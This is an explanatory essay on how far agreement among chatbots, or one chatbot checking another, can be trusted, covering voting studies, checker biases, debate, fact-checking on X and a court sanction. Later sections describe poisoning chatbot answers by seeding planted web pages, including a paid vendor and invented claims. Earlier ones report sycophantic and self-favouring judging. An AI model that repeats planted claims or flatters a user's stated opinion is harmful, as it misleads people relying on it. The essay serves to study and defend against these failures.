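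| Wrong in group B | X, Y and Z | X | Y | Z | three times |

In both groups, each chatbot is wrong twice, and each pair is wrong together exactly once. Their errors are therefore uncorrelated in both groups, but group B's majority is right three times as often as group A's. Group B's chatbots are all wrong on the same question, which leaves only one error on each of the others. The drawback is that group B gives a unanimous wrong answer, which group A never does.

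### More samples and other ways of counting

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic results in *Consensus is Not Verification*, where they tried to improve models' accuracy by collecting more answers. They gave five open models 335 yes-or-no questions on facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, drew 25 samples from each model, and counted them in five ways.

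One of the five methods was a plain majority vote. Two others used the models' stated confidence; one took the most confident answer, and the other gave confident answers more weight. A fourth gave more weight to answers that a model expected to be popular. The fifth, called "surprisingly popular", is a method developed for human crowds that can find the truth when the majority is wrong.

Suppose a crowd has to say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 80% say yes. Everyone also predicts what percentage will say yes. Those who are wrong expect nearly everyone to agree and predict 95%. Those who know about Harrisburg also know that most people don't, and they predict 80%. The average prediction is 92% yes and 8% no, but 20% actually say no. "No" is more popular than people expected, so the method picks it.

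None of the five rules consistently beat a single sample, whether the researchers counted each model's samples separately or pooled all 125. Taking the majority of a model's 25 samples changed its accuracy by between −0.1 and +5.9 points on the factual questions and between −3.1 and +1.6 points on the expert questions. On the future events, every rule did about as well as tossing a coin. Confidence helped little because it reflected agreement among the models about as well as it reflected correctness. The surprisingly popular method needs a minority that answers correctly and predicts that most others will answer differently, and the models rarely included one.

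These results are weaker evidence against voting than they may appear. With 100 factual questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so a real gain of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed. The 35 expert questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, whose compilers screened out questions that leading models of the time could answer. The five models were right on only 10% to 28% of these, far below the 50% that guessing would give, so counting more votes would mostly confirm wrong answers.

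Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard yes-or-no questions as best suited to a vote because the answers are easy to count. However, all wrong votes on such a question go to the same answer, which makes these questions the least suited to a vote in that respect.

In one of their experiments, models saw strings of 32 random characters and had to choose A, B, C or D, with no right answer. Some pairs of models still made the same choice more often than chance would explain, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For two models that each choose the four letters equally often, 0.35 would mean agreeing on 51% of the strings instead of 25%. The score already corrects for models choosing some letters more often than others, so something in the strings must have influenced both models in the same way. Perhaps both tended to pick a letter that appeared in the string.

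If several chatbots agree on something none of them could know, such as a share's price next month, they may only be guessing in the same way.

### Where votes do better

Liu reports the strongest results in favour of voting. He had Alibaba's Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared two ways of choosing among them. One, self-consistency, picks the answer that appears most often. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem once without seeing Qwen's solutions, and their answers decided which of the 12 to pick.

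The panel of other models chose better on all seven tests. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, it raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%, the highest possible from choosing among those solutions. Accuracy rose by 7.2 percentage points on olympiad mathematics and 2.4 points on a test of general knowledge. The gain on graduate-level science was 2.6 points, which could be due to chance, but it was 6.6 points when DeepSeek wrote the solutions.

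Even with 32 samples from Qwen, its majority answer was right on only 43.3% of the 2024 competition problems. When Qwen and the three other models each answered once, their majority was right on 70%.

Some of that advantage could come from adding stronger models to Qwen. Liu therefore also compared votes among different models with votes among repeated samples of a single model, averaged over the same four models. On the 2024 competition, votes among different models still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher. On the 2025 competition and the science questions, the difference was between −0.8 and +3.6 points, so the large advantage appeared only on the 30 problems from 2024.

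Voting works well for mathematics because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so two matching votes out of four can be enough to win. But on multiple-choice questions, most of the wrong votes can go to one tempting option.

When chatbots estimate a quantity, the equivalent of a majority vote is the middle answer. Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, had three models from different companies estimate the weights of people and small objects and the prices of products from photographs. On average, the middle of the three estimates was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses. It also beat the mean, which one extreme guess can distort. Sampling one model repeatedly brought no significant benefit.

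Part of that 68% is arithmetic, because the middle of three guesses can never be the furthest from the truth. Taking the middle guess is still useful for someone who doesn't know which of the three chatbots is furthest off, and Talebirad and colleagues found that no model was consistently the best. But the middle guess can be poor. Even when the models had the product's name as well as its picture, the middle price was off by 45% on average.

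The results conflict less than they seem to. Liu compared votes mainly with repeated answers from one model, which share most of their errors. Kohli and the Colombian study compared votes with the best model in the group, which is harder to beat, and used questions with two to four options. Their panels also mixed strong and weak models, especially in the Colombian study, where individual accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. Liu accepts that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members differ widely in accuracy. On a programming test, his four models scored between 81.1% and 93.3%, and their vote scored 90.9%.

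### How far to trust a unanimous answer

Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and right on 90.9% of those. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time, so unanimity was a good sign. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimous on only about 3% of the pairs, but right on 99.99% of those. The error rate on unanimous answers was therefore hundreds of times higher for Kohli's judges than it would have been for independent ones.

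In that experiment, though, Kohli counted a judgement as right if it matched the most common answer among 100 people, and deliberately included many pairs of sentences on which those people disagreed. Suppose the first sentence is "A woman is carrying two full shopping bags" and the second is "The woman has just been to a shop". Some people will say that the second follows, and others that it may or may not be true. If 48 of the 100 choose one answer and 45 the other, nine models that all side with the 45 would be counted as wrong, though they have hardly made a mistake.

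Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the models' shared errors, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed. The models also shared a tendency to label pairs as contradictions when people didn't, which accounted for about half of the wrong judgements on the pairs that all nine got wrong.

Liu's four models answered questions with more definite answers. The table shows how often their most common answer was right, by the number of models that gave it.

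| Test | Right overall | Share of questions with all four agreeing | Right when all four agreed | Right when exactly three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 97% | 94% | 98.5% | 87% |
| Competition mathematics (500 problems) | 96% | 85% | 99.5% | 89% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 73% | 53% | 92.5% | 78% |
| Graduate-level science | 37% | 13% | 77% | 64% |
| General knowledge, ten options | 46% | 48% | 70% | 33% |

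On the 500 competition problems, one dissenting vote raised the risk of error from 0.5% to 11%. On general knowledge, an answer with three of the four votes was wrong twice as often as it was right. The models scored unusually badly on the science and general-knowledge tests, so the figures for current chatbots are probably better. Still, the table shows that the reliability of a four-to-one vote like the man's can depend heavily on the kind of question.

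All four models gave the same "wrong" answer to six of the science questions. Liu checked these by hand and found that two of the answers were correct but worded differently from the official ones. Counting those two as correct raises the accuracy of the unanimous answers from 77% to 85%. The other four answers followed a shared convention or assumption. In one case, all the models gave an amount of energy per mole, the usual unit in textbooks, but the official answer was per gram.

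A vote among chatbots can't produce a right answer that none of them gave. Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3%. In a smaller test, all 18 models failed on 5 of 63 hard programming problems. Where the wrong answers differed, a user comparing them would at least have noticed a problem.

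Unanimity is hardest to interpret on questions of judgement. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions and classify why the pupil had gone wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.78, but with the considered judgement of two trained people at only 0.52 to 0.60. All three models tended to diagnose a gap in the pupil's understanding too often, so a vote among them would mostly have repeated the error.

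The human judgement was also open to doubt. Before they discussed their differences, the two people agreed with each other at 0.59, no better than the models agreed with their final verdict. But Cohn and colleagues' result shows that a parent who asks three chatbots why a child keeps failing at fractions may get three answers based on the same way of interpreting the evidence.

### When the user doesn't know which model is best

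The best model in a group is a demanding standard for a vote to meet, because nobody knows which model it is until someone has marked hundreds of answers. Which model is best can also change when the task changes slightly. The best of Kohli's judges was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on one set of sentences and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, with the same instructions. In Chen's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the easier mix, but the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the harder test.

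Choosing the best model for each question is no easier. Chen tested four automatic methods for predicting from a question's wording which of 15 models would get it right. None did meaningfully better than always using the model that was best overall. In one method, GPT-5 mini read a description of every model's strengths before choosing, and it picked the same model every time.

Someone who would otherwise choose a chatbot at random can expect more correct answers from a majority vote. On Colombian law, the majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the average model.

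However, few people choose a chatbot entirely at random. Public rankings don't reliably identify the best model for a given question, but they separate the leading models from the weak ones. Each of the top four models on Colombian law was right more than 85% of the time, so anyone using one of them would have lost accuracy by accepting the majority answer of all 15. A user should therefore poll only chatbots of about the same standard. This matters more than including chatbots from as many developers as possible, since Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families hardly reduces false agreement.

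Even among equals, the majority answer itself may be little better than a single chatbot's. Suppose three leading chatbots are each right on 92% of yes-or-no questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues measured. Under Liu's model of question difficulty, a vote among them would turn out like this:

| Result of the vote | Share of questions | Majority answer right |
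|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 90% | 96% |
| Two against one | 10% | 62% |
| All questions | 100% | 93% |

Someone who always accepted the majority answer would gain less than one percentage point in accuracy over using a single chatbot. The vote count is much more useful for showing which answers need checking. A user who reliably looked up the answer whenever the vote was split would check one question in ten, and his error rate would fall from 8% to 3.5%. The remaining errors would be those on which all three chatbots agreed.

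Polling many more chatbots adds little. Five of Kohli's judges provided 90% of the independent information that all nine did. For the man with the painkiller, three leading chatbots from different developers would be enough. If one disagrees, the reason it gives may be more useful to him than two more votes, particularly if it mentions a risk he can ask his pharmacist about.

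## Asking one chatbot to check another's answer

The man with the painkiller could paste the first chatbot's answer into a second one and ask whether it is right. This can be a stronger check than asking more chatbots his question, because the second chatbot has a specific answer to examine. It may point out a missing warning about blood pressure that it would also have left out of its own answer.

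The drawback is that the second chatbot no longer has to produce its own answer. When asked to name the year the bridge opened, it could give any of a hundred years, so a match with the first answer is some evidence that the answer is right. But if it only has to accept or reject 1911, it could agree simply because it tends to accept the answers it is shown.

The value of a checker's approval depends on the same fraction as before, which is how often it approves a right answer divided by how often it approves a wrong one. Suppose the first chatbot is right 80% of the time and the checker approves 95% of right answers. If the checker approves only 20% of wrong answers, its approval raises the probability that the answer is right to 95%. If it approves 70% of wrong answers, the probability rises only to 84%. Like the followers of Goldman's guru, a checker that approves everything adds no evidence.

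### What can sway a checker

The wording of an answer can affect how a chatbot judges it, even when the content is the same. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a list and padded them by repeating the list in other words. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model judged the padded version better in 91% of cases. GPT-4 did so in only 9%, so stronger models may be harder to fool in this way.

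The user's apparent opinion can also affect a chatbot's assessment. In the same year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic asked five chatbots to comment on pieces of writing. The comments were more favourable when the user claimed to like the text and less favourable when they claimed to dislike it. It is better to ask whether a statement is true without mentioning who wrote it or what the user thinks of it.

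A checker may also favour text that resembles its own. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judge summaries of news articles. The models scored their own summaries higher than others that human readers considered just as good. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, the models' preference for them also grew.

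Using another company's chatbot as the checker only partly solves this, because Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges also favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. But a model that prefers one text to another won't necessarily approve a false statement, and these experiments don't show how often a checker would.

### How often two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett and colleagues measured this with 15 open models from five families, ranging from very small ones to one of the largest available. Some claims were short statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia." Others were answers to the TruthfulQA questions about popular misconceptions. In the remaining three datasets, the model had to judge a claim against a text, such as a film review. After each claim, the researchers asked "Is this claim true?" and compared the model's probabilities for "yes"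 and "no".

The researchers first counted a claim as accepted if "yes" was the more likely answer. By that standard, two models both accepted 30.2% of the false claims on average. Much of this came from a tendency to answer yes. The figure fell to 13.3% when the researchers raised the probability of "yes" required for each model until it accepted only as many claims as a classifier trained on its internal activations did. Someone who types "is this right?" can't adjust that threshold, so 30% is the more realistic figure for these models.

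Even with the higher bar, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false on the three datasets with texts. On the short statements, less than 3% were false.

The 37% would be lower for a leading chatbot's answers, which are wrong much less often than the claims in this part of the experiment, exactly half of which were false. The figure implies that two models were roughly twice as likely to both accept a true claim as to both accept a false one, while 8% implies that they were about 12 times as likely. If two such models approved an answer from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the probability that the answer is right would rise to about 89% in the first case and 98% in the second.

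Current chatbots should do better than this. Many of the 15 models tested are small or old, and the researchers had them answer in one word and switched off reasoning in the six that offer it. However, the claims came from ready-made tests, and Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors overlap more when one model judges text that another has written.

Choosing a checker from a different model family made little difference when Gorbett and colleagues tested it using the models' internal activations instead of their text answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, but knowing the models' families isn't enough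 to identify the better pairs. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The rest would be expected by chance given the models' error rates, and only a more accurate checker can reduce them.

### Asking about the opposite claim

A user without an answer key can still expose some shared errors by asking each chatbot about a claim and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same statement with "larger" in place of "smaller". Even a user who knows no arithmetic can tell that exactly one of these is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake, and two models that each accept both share an error.

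The test can't detect the error when a model wrongly accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller", because the two wrong answers are as consistent with each other as two right ones would be. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs of statements and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true statement, so the test reveals the error. In the other 4, they appear to agree on the truth.

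The number of shared errors the test exposes depends on how readily the models answer yes. It exposed 71% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, but only 30% to 78% after the researchers corrected for this tendency. A model that never contradicts itself can still be wrong, so the test probably works less well on the best chatbots, which contradict themselves less often. The models' answers would look the same if the true and false statements in a pair changed places, so no analysis of the yes and no answers alone can show which statement is true.

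Asking the painkiller question in reverse, as described earlier, is a test of this kind. Using a new chat for each statement keeps the first reply from influencing the second. The statements need to be worded so that exactly one of them is true. "The bridge opened before 1915" and "The bridge opened in 1915 or later" meet this requirement, but "The bridge opened in 1911" and "The bridge opened in 1921" don't, because both could be false. Models sometimes misinterpret the word "not", so it's best to choose a pair that doesn't need it.

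### Better questions for a checker

Simply asking a model whether its answer is right catches few errors. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) compared this with a form of cross-examination. One model, the examiner, receives a claim and writes questions about it. The model that made the claim answers them, and the examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before it decides whether the claim is correct.

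In one example, the examiner checks the claim that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard. It asks whether beards were common among Roman emperors and whether any records or paintings show Augustus with one. The other model answers no to both, and the examiner rejects the claim.

The table shows how well ChatGPT detected its own wrong answers in 2023. The ranges cover four sets of factual questions.

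| Type of check | Wrong answers that the check rejected | Rejected answers that really were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 18–36% | 78–85% |
| Cross-examination without follow-up questions | 68–73% | 75–84% |
| Cross-examination | 71–77% | 75–85% |
| Majority verdict of several cross-examinations | 76–84% | 82–87% |

About 23% of ChatGPT's answers to the trivia questions were wrong. Among the answers it kept when asked "are you sure?", about 20% would still be wrong, compared with only about 8% of those that passed cross-examination. However, the examiner would also reject about 34 right answers in every 1,000.

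ChatGPT played both parts, so this improvement came entirely from better questions, not from a second source of knowledge. Most of it came from the first round of questions. But cross-examination works by finding contradictions, so, like the opposite-claim test, it can miss a false answer that is consistent with the model's other answers. A model that has learned a popular misconception may also have learned supporting details that fit it.

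A user can do something similar by hand and improve on it by keeping the original answer out of the second conversation. The man could ask one chatbot which questions would test the advice he got. It might suggest asking whether the painkiller raises blood pressure and whether it weakens any blood pressure tablets. He could then put those questions to another chatbot without mentioning the advice, so that the answers are blind again.

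Some evidence suggests that a chatbot checks an answer better when it can't see the original. In 2023 Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta had a Llama model write short biographies, list questions to check their facts, answer those questions separately without the draft in view, and then revise the text. The share of facts that Wikipedia supported rose from 56% to 71%. When the model wrote the questions and answers together, with the draft in view, the share rose only to 61%.

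Separate questions also work well for long answers. If an answer contains twenty statements, a general "yes, this is accurate" doesn't show which ones the checker examined. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind had GPT-3.5 split long answers into single facts and look each one up with Google. Its verdicts matched those of paid human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged the model correct in 76.

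Some claims remain hard for chatbots to check even with web search. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated. The models had to predict each claim's rating on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They did poorly, and web search improved their results only moderately. Giving them summaries of PolitiFact's own articles helped much more.

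Part of the difficulty was the rating scale, since even a careful reader might not guess whether PolitiFact had called a claim "False" or "Mostly False". A model given PolitiFact's summary practically has the answer. A user can likewise find a reliable page, paste it in, and ask the chatbot which sentence supports the claim. This is easier for the chatbot, and the user can check its answer by reading that one sentence.

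Asking a chatbot to "find the errors" has the opposite weakness from asking "is this right?", because it implies that there are errors. The best evidence comes from computer code. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise programs written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Users who ask a chatbot to find errors in a factual answer should also expect some invented objections, and look each one up.

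### Letting chatbots debate

In a debate, models also see each other's arguments. Yilun Du and colleagues tried this in 2023 with three copies of ChatGPT, which answered a question, read one another's answers and then revised their own. On 100 school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 77% for a single copy to 85% after the debate. A majority vote reached 81%, so debate gained four percentage points over voting. In a broader comparison in 2024, Andries Smit and colleagues found that debate did not reliably beat simpler methods such as self-consistency.

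One reason may be that a model can switch from a right answer to a wrong one after reading another model's answer, as happened in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. A user who pastes answers back and forth until two chatbots agree may therefore end up with a worse answer than he started with. The chatbots also haven't reached that agreement independently.

Debate has done better at helping an outsider decide. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. The models could quote the story, and software marked the quotations that were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. The genuine quotations probably explain much of this improvement. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate that same year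 with weaker models as judges. Debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on other kinds of questions.

A user can try this by asking for the best case for each answer, with a quotation from a named source for every main point. The user then has to check the quotations against the sources, because an ordinary chatbot has no software that marks which ones are genuine.

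### How people use AI fact-checks

Even a good check helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested this with 2,159 Americans in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2024). Participants saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would share it. Depending on their group, they also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT, a fact-check by people, or none.

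ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true ones, it confirmed only 3, called 4 false, and was unsure about 13. Participants who saw these verdicts were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than participants who saw none. Fact-checks by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 percentage points, mainly by raising belief in the true ones, which ChatGPT could rarely confirm.

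ChatGPT's mistakes also misled people. Belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by 13 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points, so some readers seem to have taken "I can't tell" as mild support. With so few headlines, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Some participants could choose whether to see each ChatGPT verdict. Those who looked were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false. They may have chosen to see verdicts on headlines they already found believable, so this doesn't prove that the verdicts misled them.

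A chatbot that can search for recent news should confirm far more true headlines than GPT-3.5 did. Newer evidence comes from the social network X, where users can ask Grok, the network's own chatbot, or Perplexity whether a post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed about 1.7 million such requests from 2025. It also reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which fact-checks by these chatbots made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in comparable studies. But participants' responses depended on their political party when they knew that a verdict came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

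Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on only 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6%, one called the post true and the other false. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other on only 64% of the posts, so many of these posts have no agreed verdict.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found much more agreement when they considered only clear verdicts. They gave a Perplexity model several hundred posts that Grok had already judged. When Perplexity reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Where Grok's verdict was mixed, Perplexity judged 100 of 167 claims accurate. Someone who consults both chatbots will therefore often get verdicts that differ in some way, but direct contradictions are less common.

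Grok rarely gives its users much to check. Wack and Warren found that only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest offered no support. Users may not open a link even when they get one. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which few people looked at the evidence behind an AI answer.

Fast-moving news and faked images are particularly hard for Grok. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and conflicting replies. When users asked about an AI-generated video of a bombed airport, some replies confirmed the damage and others denied it, sometimes within the same minute. A user who asked only once would not have seen the contradiction. In the 2026 Middle East conflict, reviewers for ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*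 (2026) found that Grok judged some posts correctly but missed manipulated material in others.

The first chatbot can also influence a person's own checking. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 87% of participants used at least one checking tool, but some asked the same chatbot that had given them the answer. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner, specifically when its answer was wrong. A user can thus still accept a friendly chatbot's answer after finding something elsewhere that contradicts it.

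### The lawyer who used several chatbots

In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined Amir Mostafavi, a lawyer who had relied on chatbots to check each other, $10,000. He told the court that he had written drafts of his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and then run the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. Of the 23 quotations from earlier court decisions in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated.

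James Mixon, the court's managing attorney, identified the other platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok. Mixon (2025), *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, concludes that AI cannot verify AI and that the tools "amplified each other's fabrications". The court's opinion isn't enough to establish this, because it doesn't record how Mostafavi worded his requests, whether the chatbots could search a legal database, or what they replied. Mostafavi admitted that he hadn't read the enhanced briefs before filing them, so he may also have missed a warning.

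The fabrications would have been hard to catch with a general request to look for errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, ChatGPT invented whole cases, but most of the cases in Mostafavi's briefs were real and only the quotations were false. One brief quoted a 2011 decision, *Schimmel v. Levin*, on the rules for summary judgment, a procedure for deciding a case without a trial. The decision exists but never mentions summary judgment. A chatbot could have correctly confirmed the case's name, court and year without catching the false quotation.

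The opposing lawyers apparently didn't notice the fabrications either until the court raised them. The judges found them by opening the decisions and looking for the quoted words.

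## Finding out whether the chatbots read the same web pages

Chatbots whose models have little in common can still make the same mistake if they take it from the same web page. Shared web pages are easier to investigate than shared training text, because a chatbot that searches the web usually links to some of the pages it used.

### From the question to the cited page

Suppose a user asks two chatbots what year the bridge in a small town opened. Each goes through roughly these steps:

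1. The model decides whether to search the web or answer from its training alone.
2. It turns the question into one or more search queries, whose wording may differ from the user's.
3. A search index returns a list of matching pages.
4. Software ranks the pages, drops most of them and passes text from the rest to the model.
5. The model writes an answer from that text and from what it learned in training, and links to some of the pages.

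The two chatbots may search the same index. When ChatGPT's web search launched in 2024, it relied partly on Microsoft's Bing, which also serves Copilot. Search engines with separate indexes can also rank the same popular page near the top. If only one page gives the year, any chatbot that searches well will find it. Neither model is likely to have learned the year in training, so both will probably repeat the one on the page, even if it is wrong.

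A user can increase the overlap between the pages two chatbots read by pasting the same leading question into both. If the question is "Why did the bridge open ten years late?", the chatbots will search for a delay, and those searches are more likely to return pages that describe one.

Retrieved text probably matters most on obscure subjects. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o extracts from web pages and had it rank products or firms. When they swapped two names throughout the extracts, well-known products such as SUVs moved an average of 2.6 places, and little-known firms such as family lawyers in Toronto moved 4.6. But just shuffling the extracts moved them almost as much, by 2.3 and 4.2 places. The experiment therefore shows mainly that the model's rankings of obscure things are unstable, and is only weak evidence that they follow what the pages contain.

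### How far the cited sources overlap

Researchers usually measure the overlap between two chatbots' sources by dividing the number of sources cited by both by the number cited by at least one. If two chatbots each cite ten pages and have two in common, the overlap is 2 out of 18, or 11%.

*Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the lowest overlap. Tannenbaum, who works for a company that monitors chatbots' citations, compared the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited on one day in June 2026 in response to 15 questions about marketing software. Of these pages, 96.4% appeared in only one chatbot's answers. ChatGPT and Copilot had no page in common on 11 of the 12 questions where he could compare them, so even a shared index would not guarantee that two chatbots cite the same pages.

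In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues looked at whole websites instead of single pages. They put 120 questions to ten chatbots, four from American companies and six from Chinese ones, and listed the sites each cited most often. Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their top ten sites.

| What was compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Pages cited by two chatbots for the same question (Tannenbaum) | 0.8% |
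| Websites cited by two chatbots for the same question (Tannenbaum) | 2.7% |
| Websites cited by a chatbot and websites in Google's top ten results (Chen and colleagues) | 4% to 15% |
| Two chatbots' 20 most-cited websites over all questions (Liu and colleagues) | 20% |
| Pages cited by the same chatbot for the same question on consecutive days (Tannenbaum) | 33% |

Two chatbots that cite different pages don't necessarily have different evidence, so these figures are less reassuring than they seem. The last row shows that a single chatbot replaces about two-thirds of its links from one day to the next, yet its answers on consecutive days would not count as independent.

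*Ask Again* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the links can change while the answer stays nearly the same. It compared the ranked lists that ChatGPT produced when asked the same question repeatedly, scoring their similarity so that 1 means identical. Pairs of lists based on the same search query scored 0.82 if ChatGPT had cited the same websites and 0.77 if it had cited different ones.

How often chatbots read the same pages also depends on the question. Thousands of pages recommend marketing software, so two chatbots can pick different ones, but few pages mention a small town's bridge, so they are more likely to pick the same ones. When Chen and colleagues moved from famous brands to niche ones, most chatbots' overlap with Google rose by three or four percentage points, while overlap between chatbots rose by only about one. But even a niche coffee maker has many reviews, so the rise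 could be larger for facts that hardly anyone has written about.

### Data voids and content seeding

Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd introduced the term "data void" in 2018 for searches that bring up few or no reliable pages. A void can be harmless until someone fills it. Lawfare, an American publication on national security, describes how propagandists fill voids by spreading a false story across fringe sites until more ordinary-looking ones pick it up, often with the same distinctive terms. A chatbot that searches for those terms then finds mostly versions of the story.

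Publishing pages for chatbots to find is called content seeding, and Liu and colleagues tested how easy it is. They invented a concept that did not appear on the web and posted an article about it on each of nine sites that chatbots often cite. Within seven days, eight of the ten chatbots they tested had cited at least one of the articles: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and the Chinese chatbots Doubao, Kimi, Wenxin and Yuanbao. DeepSeek and Qwen did not cite any.

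The chatbots didn't always repeat the articles they cited. Once the eight chatbots had begun to cite the articles, 63% of their answers linked to at least one, but only 32% contained a phrase or figure that the researchers had planted. Perplexity linked to the articles in 37% of its answers and never repeated a planted detail.

The effect was much weaker where many other pages existed. On a matter of opinion already widely discussed, only three chatbots cited the planted articles, and planted details appeared in 3.5% of their later answers. The researchers also tried ten more inventions, with one post on each of three sites. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one chatbot's answers, and a typical invention appeared in answers from about half of the chatbots.

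Anyone can buy this service. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to promote an invented research method. Within 28 minutes the vendor had placed 13 posts on five websites, and within another hour Doubao cited one of them and repeated its planted details. All the posts were written from the text Liu and colleagues supplied, so someone who looked the method up would have found five sites repeating a single source.

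### Claims planted as a test

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried something similar by himself. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he posted an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own little-visited website. The article ranked him first, citing a South Dakota contest he had invented. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that chatbots were repeating the claim by the next day. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries repeated it as fact, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

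The answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search all came from one page, which a man had written in praise of himself. A user who checked ChatGPT against Gemini would have found that two companies' chatbots agreed, and a Google search would have seemed to confirm the answer.

Nobody else had ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, so no other page contradicted Germain's. His test doesn't show that one blog post could change chatbots' answers about a well-documented fact. Chatbots don't use every blog post, either. When Liu and colleagues put 40 articles about an obscure place on their own WordPress site, no chatbot cited any of them within a week.

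After the BBC published the story, Google updated its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, which it called a clarification of existing rules. According to the BBC's follow-up, *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026), a marketing specialist repeated the trick that same week in May and got Google to describe him as good at building sandcastles. Another specialist thought that Google and ChatGPT had begun to leave out companies that put themselves first in their own rankings. That would stop the crudest version of the trick, but not one in which the praise appears on somebody else's site.

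A more serious test used an invented disease, "bixonimania." Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition supposedly caused by the light from screens, and in 2024 posted two fake papers about it on a site where scientists share work before peer review. The papers included thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy and a statement that they were made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT later described the condition as real, and that Perplexity gave a figure for how many people had it.

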